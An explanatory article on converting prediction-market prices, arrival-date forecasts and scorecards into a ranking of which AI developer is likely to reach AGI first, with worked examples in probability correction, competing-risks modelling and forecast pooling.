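A fallback rule decides how a question resolves if the event never takes place. The prices in Manifold's question about human-level AGI mix the chance of getting there first with the chance of having made the most progress if nobody does, because of its fallback rule. Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* reproduces a contract that avoids this mixing by having one option for each listed company, one for "Other" and one for "None in 2026". Readers can use these prices to calculate each company's chance of being first if somebody succeeds. Suppose the prices were 30% for Developer A, 20% for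 B, 10% for "Other" and 40% for "None". The chance that somebody succeeds would be 60%, and A's chance of being first in that case would be 30 ÷ 60 = 50%.

The "None" option could well win, because the top score on 24 November was 1,539, still 11 points short of the required 1,550. This assumes that DeFi Rate's figure uses the same style setting as the contract.

Some questions have no fixed test. Manifold's question on who would lead at the end of 2025 left the decision to its creator, who expected to look mainly at chatbots but would have picked a company with a personal assistant that seemed closer to AGI. Traders therefore had to forecast one person's opinion, including which kinds of product that person would find impressive.

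### From leading on a date to being first to AGI

A leaderboard price can still be useful evidence about who will reach AGI first, but only together with an estimate of how much leading matters. The chance that developer i is first is:

P(i first) = Σ_k P(k leads at date D) × P(i first | k leads at D)

The sum runs over every developer k that might lead on date D. For each one, you multiply its chance of leading by the chance that i would be first to AGI in that case. Suppose a developer has a 66% chance of leading at the end of the year. If it leads, it has a 40% chance of being first to AGI, and if it does not, it has a 10% chance. Its overall chance is:

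0.66 × 40% + 0.34 × 10% = 26.4% + 3.4% = 29.8%

So a clear favourite on the leaderboard has only about a 30% chance of being first to AGI. The next table extends the calculation to a whole field of developers, again with invented numbers. Each of the first three rows gives every developer's chance of being first if a particular developer leads. The last row is the average of those rows, each weighted by the chance that its developer leads.

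| Leader at date D | Chance of leading | A first | B first | C first | Anyone else first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| C | 14% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Overall | | 29.8% | 25.0% | 18.5% | 26.7% |

A is 46 points ahead of B for the top of the leaderboard but less than 5 points ahead for being first to AGI. Even if A were certain to lead the leaderboard, its chance of being first to AGI would be 40%, so a rise in its leaderboard price can't push that chance any higher. If leading the leaderboard made no difference to A's chance of being first, the leaderboard price would be irrelevant to that forecast.

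The chances in the middle of the table are hard to estimate because no exchange appears to offer prices for them, and they depend on how soon AGI arrives and how long leads usually last. The Metaculus forecasts hint that leading on Arena may matter less than in this example. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the lead on Arena passed from Google to Anthropic, yet Alphabet's forecast chance of building AGI first barely fell. Anthropic's rose by more than Alphabet's fell, but perhaps for other reasons.

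### Checking whether two questions are comparable

If two forecasts differ only in their deadlines, the gap between them may still be informative, since it partly shows how much traders expect to change between those dates. If the forecasts are about different events, they can't be averaged or ranked against each other without something like the formula above.

- **Event:** What exactly has to happen? Building AGI, claiming it and topping a leaderboard are different events, and so are topping Arena and topping LiveBench.
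- **Judge:** Who decides, and could another judge decide differently? In a case described in Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the Super Bowl halftime show without audibly singing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi interpreted its own rules more conservatively. A disputed AGI announcement could divide them in the same way.
- **Deadline:** Does the developer have to be ahead at one moment, or at any time before a date? The time of day can matter too.
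- **Entrant:** Is the option a model, a company or a group of companies, and what happens after a takeover? In Manifold's question on human-level AGI, the win goes to whoever leads the research, while in its question about the end of 2025 it would have gone to the buyer.
- **Fallback:** What happens if nobody succeeds, or if the source disappears? If Arena shut down permanently, Polymarket's year-end contract would use another source, while its December contract would go to "Other".

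## How do forecasts for each developer become a chance of being first?

A market that lists every developer as an option gives each one a chance of being first, although the prices usually need a small correction. Separate forecasts of when each developer will reach AGI are harder to convert into these chances, because a developer's chance of being first depends on its rivals' dates as well as its own.

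### Correcting the prices in one market

Only one option in a market on who will be first can win, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. The prices often don't, partly because each option has two prices. A buyer pays the ask, and a seller receives the bid, which is lower.

Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* shows how much this can matter. On 4 November 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, a contract on the favourite range, $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion, cost 68.3 cents, and a contract against it cost 37.3 cents. The two together always pay $1, so buying the second is equivalent to selling the first for 62.7 cents, which is the bid. Across all seven ranges, the asks added up to 111.5 cents and the bids to 87.1 cents. Neither total offered a sure profit, because a trader who bought all seven would have paid 111.5 cents to receive at most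 $1, and one who sold them all would have received 87.1 cents and might have owed $1.

The midpoint between the bid and the ask is usually a better estimate than either. It was 65.5 cents for the favourite, and the seven midpoints added up to 99.3 cents. Polymarket displays the midpoint as an option's price unless the bid and ask are more than 10 cents apart, in which case it displays the price of the last trade. That trade may be weeks old in a market with few traders, so looking up the bids and asks is safer.

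If the midpoints still don't add up to 100%, the simplest correction is to divide each one by their total. This scales every option by the same proportion, which may be wrong. Sports bettors tend to overpay for longshots compared with favourites, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Where this bias exists, unlikely options should be reduced by a larger proportion than likely ones.

A power correction does this by raising every price p to the same power, β, chosen so that the results add up to 1:

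Σ_i p_i^β = 1

When the prices add up to more than 100%, β is above 1, and small prices lose a larger share of their value than large ones. Shin's method gets a similar result from a model of how a bookmaker sets odds. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) explains that the bookmaker in this model maximises expected profit, knowing that some bettors have inside information. The method finds the share of insiders that would account for the odds, then removes their effect on the odds.

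Here are all three corrections for a market with invented prices that add up to 110%:

| | Midpoint | Proportional | Power (β = 1.074) | Shin (2.6% insiders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 45% | 40.9% | 42.4% | 42.2% |
| Developer B | 30% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| Developer C | 20% | 18.2% | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Developer D | 10% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Other | 5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

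The choice of method changes A's chance by at most 1.5 points. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026) compared these methods on odds from five bookmakers for 90,014 football matches. Among the methods that use only the odds, proportional rescaling was the least accurate at all five bookmakers, but only by a little. At the bookmaker where it trailed the power correction most, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the actual results was 36.58% with proportional rescaling and 36.62% with the power correction.

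Proportional rescaling was, however, the only one of these methods whose expected number of draws did not differ significantly from the real number at any of the bookmakers. Goto and colleagues suspect that draws have a weaker favourite-longshot bias than wins, so the other methods corrected them too much. Nobody has thousands of settled questions about AI developers to test whether forecasts overrate outsiders. Proportional rescaling of midpoints is therefore a reasonable default, and a gap of a point or two between developers could easily come from the choice of method.

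Rescaling the prices to add up to 100% makes little difference for the Manifold question on human-level AGI. The November 2025 prices added up to 100.7%, so rescaling moves OpenAI from 29% to 28.8%.

### From arrival dates to a winner

Sometimes the only forecasts available are separate ones for each developer, such as a 40% chance that Developer A reaches AGI within four years. Statisticians have a standard way of working with such forecasts. They developed it for patients who could die of several causes, a problem they call competing risks.

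The calculation first needs each developer's survival function, S_i(t), which is the chance that developer i has not yet reached transformative AI at time t. It starts at 100% and falls over time. Contracts with different deadlines give several points on it. For example, the Kalshi prices that Solflare showed in April 2026 implied an 85% chance that OpenAI would not have announced AGI by the start of 2027, 74% by the start of 2028 and 56% by the start of 2030. If OpenAI had made no announcement before 2027, the chance of one during 2027 was therefore about 13% (11 points out of 85). The same calculation gives about 13% a year for 2028 and 2029.

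The second quantity is the density, f_i(t), the rate at which the survival function falls at time t. The chance that developer i reaches transformative AI during a very short interval of length dt is f_i(t) dt.

To be first at time t, developer i must arrive then, and every rival must still be on the way. If the developers' dates are independent, meaning that learning one date tells you nothing about the others, you can multiply these chances together. Adding up the results for every possible time gives:

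P(i first) = ∫₀^∞ f_i(t) ∏_{j≠i} S_j(t) dt

The symbol ∏ multiplies together the survival functions of all the rivals. Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, derived the formula inside the integral for an animal exposed to several causes of death.

The calculation is much easier if each developer has a constant rate of arrival, λ_i, so that its chance of arriving in the next month stays the same for as long as it has not arrived. Then S_i(t) = e^(−λ_i t) and f_i(t) = λ_i e^(−λ_i t), and the integral simplifies to:

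P(i first) = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j

Each developer's chance of being first is its share of the total rate at which developers reach transformative AI. Suppose there are only three developers, with chances of 40%, 30% and 20% of reaching it within four years. A chance of p within four years corresponds to a yearly rate of −ln(1 − p)/4.

| | Arrives within four years | Yearly rate | First eventually | First, and within four years |
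|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40% | 0.128 | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| Developer B | 30% | 0.089 | 32.7% | 21.7% |
| Developer C | 20% | 0.056 | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| Any of them | 66.4% | 0.273 | 100% | 66.4% |

The chance that no developer arrives within four years is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6%, which leaves a 66.4% chance that at least one does. A is first in 46.8% of those cases, so its chance of arriving first within four years is 46.8% × 66.4%, or about 31%. This is 9 points below A's 40% chance of arriving in that time, because a rival sometimes arrives before A does.

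Rescaling 40%, 30% and 20% as if they were prices in one market would give A 44%, B 33% and C 22%. The result is fairly close here, but the method is wrong because all three developers could reach transformative AI within four years, so their chances of doing so need not add up to 100%.

The four-year chances also don't show when within the four years each developer is likely to arrive. If we leave out C, and all of B's 30% falls in the first year and all of A's 40% in the fourth, B is first in 30% of cases. A can be first only if B has not already arrived, so its chance is 0.70 × 40% = 28%. With constant rates, the same two forecasts would give A a 34% chance of being first and B a 24% chance. A ranking based on arrival dates therefore needs several points on each developer's curve, or a stated assumption about its shape.

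Some developers may never reach transformative AI. Four of FutureSearch's ranges for when start-ups will have a frontier model extend to "never". If every developer might fail to reach transformative AI, their chances of being first add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the chance that none of them ever does.

The formula also needs the date on which each developer would reach AGI if nobody else had reached it first. Suppose forecasters give C a 20% chance mainly because they expect it to copy whichever developer wins. C might well have AGI within four years, but it would almost never be first, even though the table gives it a 20.5% chance of being first.

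### First by a deadline, or first whenever it happens

In A's row, 47% is the chance that A is first, whenever that happens, and 31% is the chance that A is first within four years. Given that some developer gets there within four years, the chance that A is first is 31.1 ÷ 66.4, or about 47% again.

Medical statisticians call the chance of being first by a deadline the cumulative incidence. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* gives the general formula, which allows the rates to change over time:

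F_i(t) = ∫₀^t exp[−Σ_l Λ_l(s)] λ_i(s) ds

Here Λ_l(s) is developer l's rate added up from the start until time s, so the exponential term is the chance that no developer has reached transformative AI by then. Dividing F_i(t) by the total for all developers gives the chance that developer i is first if any developer gets there by the deadline.

With constant rates, this chance equals the chance of being first regardless of when AGI arrives, because each developer's share of the total rate never changes. If the shares change, the two chances can be highest for different developers. In the next illustration, there is a 30% chance that somebody reaches AGI before 2030. A is most likely to be first if AGI arrives early, and B is most likely to be first if it arrives later.

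| | First, if somebody arrives before 2030 | First, if nobody arrives before 2030 | First, whenever it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 25% = 35.5% |
| B | 25% | 45% | 0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 45% = 39.0% |
| Anyone else | 15% | 30% | 0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 30% = 25.5% |

A leads by a wide margin among early arrivals, yet B is more likely to be first overall.

The Metaculus question on who will develop the first AGI stays open until 2075, so its forecasts approximate each developer's chance of being first, whenever AGI arrives. Kalshi's contracts that pay only for announcements before 2030 cover a much shorter period. A ranking limited to arrivals before 2030 would leave out most of the cases the Metaculus crowd expects, because its central estimate for the first general AI system is later than that.

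### When the dates move together

So far the developers' dates have been independent. Suppose instead that they are perfectly aligned, with the same forecasts of 40%, 30% and 20% and the same constant rates. If A arrives early or late relative to its own forecast, B and C then arrive equally early or late relative to theirs. A always comes first in this case, because it is more likely than either rival to have arrived by any given date.

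A's chance of being first rises from 47% to 100%, even though the forecast for each developer stays the same. The chance that any developer reaches transformative AI within four years falls from 66% to 40%, because A always gets there before B and C.

Real dates are between these extremes. The strongest link between developers' dates is probably that nobody knows how hard AGI is to build. If present methods are nearly sufficient, several developers could build it soon, but if a major idea is missing, all of them may have to wait.

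Developers also share inputs, particularly chips. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes Kalshi's plan for a market in future computing power, which would make sense only if many companies worry about the same price. The article opens with jet fuel, whose price soared at the start of the Iran war and upset the plans of many airlines, but not all. A chip shortage could similarly delay most developers, but by different amounts. The dates are also linked because a technique that one developer publishes can speed up the rest, and a law that restricts training could slow every developer it covers.

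Other links between developers move their dates in opposite directions. A team that leaves OpenAI for Anthropic might delay OpenAI and help Anthropic, though it also brings ideas with it, which makes the two more alike. If the supply of chips is fixed, an extra order for one developer leaves fewer for its rivals.

Analysts can include these links in a simulation by adding a common factor, something uncertain that affects every developer. A simple version has two equally likely worlds, one where AGI is near and one where it is far off.

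| | A within four years | B within four years | C within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | 70% | 54% | 37% |
| AGI is far off | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Average | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The averages are the same four-year chances as before. Each run of the simulation then has three steps:

1. Pick one of the two worlds at random.
2. Draw a date for each developer from its forecast in that world, independently of the others.
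3. Record which date is earliest, and whether it falls within four years.

One run might pick the world where AGI is near and draw dates of 2.3 years for A, 1.1 years for B and 10.4 years for C, so B wins that run. After 100,000 runs, the share that each developer has won is its chance of being first, with a random error of only about 0.2 points. This example is simple enough to calculate exactly with the constant-rate formula in each world:

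| | Independent dates | Near or far world | Perfectly aligned dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first eventually | 47% | 51% | 100% |
| B first eventually | 33% | 32% | 0% |
| C first eventually | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Anyone within four years | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| A first, and within four years | 31% | 27% | 40% |

The common factor makes A more likely to be first eventually but less likely to be first within four years. When A arrives early, its rivals are now usually fast too, so they beat it more often.

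Going from independent dates to this common factor changes A's chance of being first eventually by only 4 points, and going on to perfect alignment changes it by another 49. What matters is how much uncertainty is left that affects one developer and not the others. Suppose A's expected date is one year before B's, and both dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ = 5 years. If the correlation between the dates is ρ, then:

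P(A before B) = Φ(1 / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If one developer has a one-year lead and each developer's date has a standard deviation of five years, the leader's chance of being first is 56% when the dates are independent, 58% when ρ is 0.5, 67% when it is 0.9 and 84% when it is 0.98. A one-year lead therefore makes little difference unless the developers share nearly all of their uncertainty.

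We can't tell from records of who came first how closely the dates are linked. Tsiatis proved that, for any pattern of winners and winning times, there is a set of independent dates that would produce the same pattern. A model with independent dates could therefore fit the record perfectly and still be wrong about the dates behind it. In his example with two diseases, a calculation that treats the diseases as independent gives a 2% chance of surviving the first disease alone to age 8 (in arbitrary units), when the true chance can be 45%. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption of independence "untestable and unjustifiable" for cancer patients, and Statistical Horizons questions it because heart disease and cancer may share risk factors.

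Analysts could collect the dates on which each developer passed earlier milestones, such as a given score on a test, and measure how strongly those dates were correlated. Medical statisticians cannot do this for causes of death, because when a patient dies of heart disease, no one can observe when cancer would have killed them. A developer that comes second still reaches the milestone, so analysts can record its date too. They would still have to judge whether the same correlations apply to AGI, and followers' dates may be early because they copied the leader.

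*Understanding competing risks* reports that the most common way to simulate competing risks is to draw a separate date for each one and take the earliest. It also reports that this method has been heavily criticized because most of those dates are hypothetical. Forecasters can avoid hypothetical dates by estimating the chance that developer A reaches transformative AI first during a given year, if no developer has reached it by the start of that year. These estimates already account for any links between developers, so nobody has to assume independence.

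| Invented forecasts | A is first this year, if nobody has arrived yet | B is first this year, if nobody has arrived yet | Nobody has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6% | 4% | 90% |
| Year 2 | 8% | 8% | 75.6% |
| Year 3 | 8% | 12% | 60.5% |

A's chance of being first within three years is 6% + 0.90 × 8% + 0.756 × 8% = 19.2%. The same sum for B is 20.3%, so B overtakes A in the third year. The drawback is that forecasters have to answer one question per developer per year, each time imagining that nobody has succeeded yet.

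### What single-developer contracts can establish

Some prediction markets, such as Kalshi's on announcements of AGI, have prices for one developer and for the whole field but not for each rival. These prices only set limits on a developer's chance of being first.

The price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 was 44% in early April 2026, so its chance of being the first to announce by then was at most 44%. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) lists the price for any company as 57% on 28 March. If a company does announce before 2030, the chance that OpenAI was first is therefore at most 44 ÷ 57, or about 77%.

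These prices could both be exactly right even if OpenAI had no chance of being first. For example, another company could announce AGI before 2030 in 57 of 100 possible futures, with OpenAI following a month later in 44 of those 57.

The limit had changed a good deal by June, when Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* listed OpenAI's price at 46% and the any-company price was 71%.

| | OpenAI before 2030 | Any company before 2030 | OpenAI's maximum share of first announcements | OpenAI's share with independent dates and constant rates |
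|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March and early April 2026 | 44% | 57% | 77% | 69% |
| June 2026 | 46% | 71% | 65% | 50% |

OpenAI's own price rose slightly, but its maximum share fell by 12 points because traders had become much more confident that somebody would announce. The last column treats all the other companies as a single rival. Its figures are probably too exact, because one company's claim could easily prompt another to make its own.

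The two contracts also have slightly different rules, since the any-company contract is stricter about what counts as an announcement. The limit should still hold, because an OpenAI statement that satisfied the stricter rule would presumably satisfy the looser one too. OpenAI's chance of making an announcement that meets the stricter rule should therefore be no higher than the price of its contract.

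Errors in the prices are a bigger problem. On 28 March the any-company contract was priced at 51% for an announcement before April 2028 but 48% for one before July 2028. These can't both be correct probabilities, because any announcement before April is also before July. If the 57% were off by up to three points, OpenAI's maximum share could be anywhere from 73% to 81%. This range doesn't account for the interest that traders forgo by tying up money until 2030.

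Prices for the individual rivals would add a minimum. If p_i is the chance that developer i arrives by the deadline, then:

P(anyone arrives) − Σ_{j≠i} p_j ≤ P(i first by the deadline) ≤ p_i

The left side subtracts every case in which a rival might have been first. For the three invented developers, if the chance that anyone arrives within four years is 66.4%, A's chance of being first in that time must be between 66.4% − 30% − 20% = 16.4% and 40%. If links between the dates lower the chance of any arrival to 55%, as in the example with two worlds, A's minimum falls to about 5%. If Kalshi had contracts on each of OpenAI's rivals and their prices added up to 30%, then on the spring prices OpenAI's chance of being first to announce before 2030 would be at least 57% − 30% = 27%, and its share of first announcements would be between 47% and 77%.

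## How are several sources combined into one ranking?

In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters thought Google was the developer most likely to build AGI first, while Manifold traders favoured OpenAI. An analyst who wants one ranking from both has to combine their probabilities, which is called pooling. Other analysts use a scorecard, which ranks developers on factors such as computing power and talent and averages the ranks. With either method, small choices by the analyst can change which developer comes first.

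### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest method is linear pooling, a weighted average of the probabilities that the sources give each developer:

P(i first) = Σ_s w_s P_s(i first)

A developer's combined probability is the sum of w_s × P_s over all sources, where P_s is the probability from source s, w_s is the weight of that source, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, Google's combined probability from the November 2025 readings is 0.5 × 34.6% + 0.5 × 24% = 29.3%. OpenAI's is 25.1% and Anthropic's is 15.1%.

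Averaging requires the sources to have the same list of options, but Metaculus and Manifold have different lists. Pettigrew (2022) notes that there are few proposals for pooling opinions about different sets of propositions, and he thinks the existing ones have undesirable features. The easy solution here is to merge all the smaller options into "anyone else", which gets about 31%.

Merging them doesn't affect the other figures. Google's average, for example, depends only on what each source gives Google. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method with this property that also preserves any opinion all the sources share. Dietrich and List consider it a fair compromise between people who disagree, but a poor way to combine the evidence behind their opinions.

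### Averaging the log-odds

The main alternative is to average log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, −2.2 for 10%, −4.6 for 1% and −6.9 for 0.1%. On this scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is slightly bigger than the step from 50% to 10%.

To pool forecasts this way, an analyst averages each developer's log-odds, converts the averages back into probabilities and divides them by their total so that they add up to 100%. Theorists usually study a close relative called logarithmic or geometric pooling, which is identical when there are only two outcomes:

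P(i first) = c ∏_s P_s(i first)^(w_s)

The constant c makes the results add up to 100%. For the November readings, both versions give figures within 0.2 points of the plain average, because the two crowds' forecasts were fairly close.

The methods give very different results when one source's probability is close to zero. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of two weather models. A well-informed model gives a 0.1% chance of a hurricane, and a poorly informed one gives 20%. The plain average is about 10%, while logarithmic pooling gives about 1.6%. The methods could differ in the same way for a start-up that one source has studied closely and another has barely considered.

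### When each method is justified

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the pooling methods that existed by then. The best argument for logarithmic pooling concerns news that reaches everyone. Suppose one source gives Developer A a 20% chance of being first and another gives it 60%. A then publishes a result that is three times as likely if A will be first as if it won't, so the odds from each source should triple.

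| | Update each source, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 62.3% | 66.7% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 64.8% | 64.8% |

With linear pooling, the combined forecast depends on whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence, which seems arbitrary. Methods that avoid this problem are called externally Bayesian. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all of them and gives conditions under which logarithmic pooling is the right one.

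This argument depends on the sources having the same information and interpreting it differently. If each source has private evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose several experts start from a low estimate and each then finds separate evidence that raises it to 90%. Together they have more evidence than any one of them has alone, so the pooled probability should be above 90%.

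Neyman and Roughgarden choose the pooling method according to how the forecast will be scored. They match linear pooling with the quadratic score and logarithmic pooling with the logarithmic score. The quadratic score penalises the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it heavily penalises a forecaster who gave that outcome almost no chance. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that if a forecaster pays several experts by the same rule that determines her own pay, the matching method gives her the highest guaranteed profit.

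Linear pooling is also the natural choice when you think one source is right but have no idea which. In an example from the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert gives a claim a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. Averaging the log-odds would give 3.2%, as if the truth probably lay between the two estimates.

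The choice between a plain average and logarithmic pooling hardly matters for the leading developers, and the plain average is easier to check. The review *Combining forecasts* (1989) concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. For developers unlikely to come first, logarithmic pooling is probably better if the lowest forecast comes from someone who has studied the company, but a careless forecast of 0.1% can pull the result down much too far.

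### Extremising

Averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious. Extremising corrects this by moving a pooled probability p towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer:

t(p) = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%, and with a = 1 nothing changes.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two causes of the excess caution. The first is that the scale ends at 0% and 100%. If the best possible estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90, so random errors pull down the average but not the median.

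The second cause also affects medians. People who know they are missing information sensibly keep their forecasts closer to 50%. If several people say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than any one of those people.

How much to extremise therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a coin drawn at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see the coin land heads once and correctly put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The pooled probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but it is 4/5 if they saw separate flips, the value the formula gives with a = 2. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from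 them alone which answer is right.

The evidence for extremising comes mostly from geopolitics. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula with one adjustable number on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. It was more accurate than several common methods. According to the online post *aggregating forecasts*, they estimated that the best value of a was between 1.161 and 3.921, which is a wide range. Baron and colleagues have also found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because people had been overconfident.

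The case for extremising forecasts about AI developers is weaker because forecasters mostly see the same product launches, test results and news reports. Traders on Manifold can also see the current price before they bet, so they already know something about what the others think.

Extremising keeps the options in the same order but can change the gaps between them, and those gaps then depend on how the analyst has grouped the options. For a list of developers, the equivalent of the formula is to raise every probability to the power a and rescale the results to sum to 100%. With a = 1.5, Google's pooled chance in November 2025 rises from 29% to 31% if "anyone else" is a single option, but to 38% if the analyst splits "anyone else" into five equal options, even though the forecasts for Google are the same. Leaving the pooled figures as they are seems the safest default.

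### Old readings and weights

Mixing old forecasts with new ones can distort a ranking far more than the choice of formula used to combine them. The table shows plain averages of forecasts from different dates.

| Readings averaged | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus June 2026, Manifold April 2025 | 26.6% | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Metaculus June 2026, Manifold November 2025 | 28.6% | 25.3% | 19.2% |
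| Metaculus November 2025, Manifold November 2025 | 29.3% | 25.1% | 15.1% |

The first row has Google and OpenAI almost tied only because it combines readings more than a year apart. Google was 11 points behind in the older source and 11.5 points ahead in the newer one, so the averages alone could wrongly suggest that forecasters considered the two companies equally likely to win. The second row has a similar problem with Anthropic, which rose on Metaculus after November 2025. Manifold's traders may have changed their minds about it too.

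Equal weights are a choice as well, and an analyst might reasonably give one source more weight for any of three reasons.

The first is a better track record. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) note in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that such weights require data on past performance. Neyman and Roughgarden show that an analyst can learn good weights by adjusting them after each result, and that the analyst's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of questions. But there will be only one first AGI, so any weights would have to come from other questions, such as who will top a leaderboard next month. A crowd that is good at those questions may be no better than others at predicting AGI.

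The second possible weight is the amount of trading or the number of participants. Metaculus and Manifold had almost equal numbers of participants in November 2025, so weighting by participants would have changed almost nothing. Trading volume can also mislead, because one frequent trader adds more to it than ten people who each make a single small bet.

The third reason, which seems the strongest here, is how closely the question matches the event. Because of its fallback rule, Manifold's price partly measures progress towards AGI rather than who builds it first. This supports giving Metaculus more than half the weight but doesn't determine how much more. An exact figure isn't needed to find the leader in this case, because with the November 2025 readings, Google stays ahead of OpenAI unless Manifold has more than about 73% of the weight.

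### Counting the same opinion twice

An average also gives a forecast too much weight if one source copies it from another. Suppose a third website had repeated the Metaculus figures in November 2025. Weighting all three sources equally would have given Google 31.1% and OpenAI 23.8%, increasing Google's lead from 4.2 points to 7.3 without any new evidence. Similarly, an analyst who treated Solflare's copies of Kalshi's prices as a separate source would count the same traders twice.

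Partial copying is harder to spot. If n sources are equally accurate and each pair of them has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four sources with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a fuller model for dependent sources. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts about AI developers, but it is probably high, since one well-known analyst's article can change the forecasts of several crowds at once. Agreement among five websites may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

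### FutureSearch's scorecard

A scorecard can include evidence that no market has priced separately, such as the quality of each developer's staff. For example, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* uses a scorecard to forecast whose AI systems will be best, "broadly construed", at the end of 2026. It ranks five developers from 1 (best) to 5 on five factors, based mainly on how things stood when Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were their makers' leading models.

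| | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best mean rank, yet the author picks Anthropic, because he gives more weight to talent and to R&D automation, the use of AI to speed up a developer's own research. He doesn't say how much more. If each of those two factors has weight w and the other three have weight 1, the weighted totals are:

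- Google: 2 + 1 + 1 + 3w + 3w = 4 + 6w
- Anthropic: 1 + 5 + 5 + w + w = 11 + 2w
- OpenAI: 3 + 3 + 4 + 2w + 2w = 10 + 4w

A lower total is better, so Anthropic passes Google when w is above 1.75. When w is 1.75, talent and R&D automation together have about 54% of the total weight, compared with 40% when all five factors count equally. The author also gives Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place", which matches the totals when w is exactly 3.

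A weight of 2 or 3 is defensible if AI-driven research will decide which developer is first, as the author believes. But he gave each of the five developers the same rank for talent as for R&D automation. These may be separate strengths that happen to coincide, or a good impression of a company may have raised both ranks. If they are one factor, equal weights count it twice. Merging them improves Google's mean rank to 1.75 and leaves Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 3.0.

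Model quality also overlaps with the other factors, because data, computing power and talent produce good models. The author thinks data matters less than people believe, because Anthropic leads in model quality despite having the least data. If he is right, it would make sense to give data less weight, which would also help Anthropic.

### Why ranks can mislead

Ranks don't show how far apart two developers are. The author describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as "effectively tied" on model quality, yet their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If all three were ranked 2 there, OpenAI's mean rank would improve to 2.6 and Anthropic's would worsen to 2.8, so they would swap places. On data, the author calls Google "utterly dominant", but it ranks only one place above Meta.

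Scores can preserve these distances. The invented scores below, out of 10, rank Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in the same order as the author does on every factor. The factors have equal weights, but Anthropic now comes first overall.

| | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.90 |
| Google | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.58 |
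| OpenAI | 8.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.56 |

Ranks also change when developers join or leave the list. If the author had left out Meta and xAI and ranked the other three from 1 to 3, Anthropic would have come first with a mean rank of 1.8, followed by Google with 2.0 and OpenAI with 2.2. Anthropic, which came last on data and compute, would have ranked 3 on each instead of 5, while Google's ranks would all have stayed the same. Removing only Meta or only xAI would have left Google ahead.

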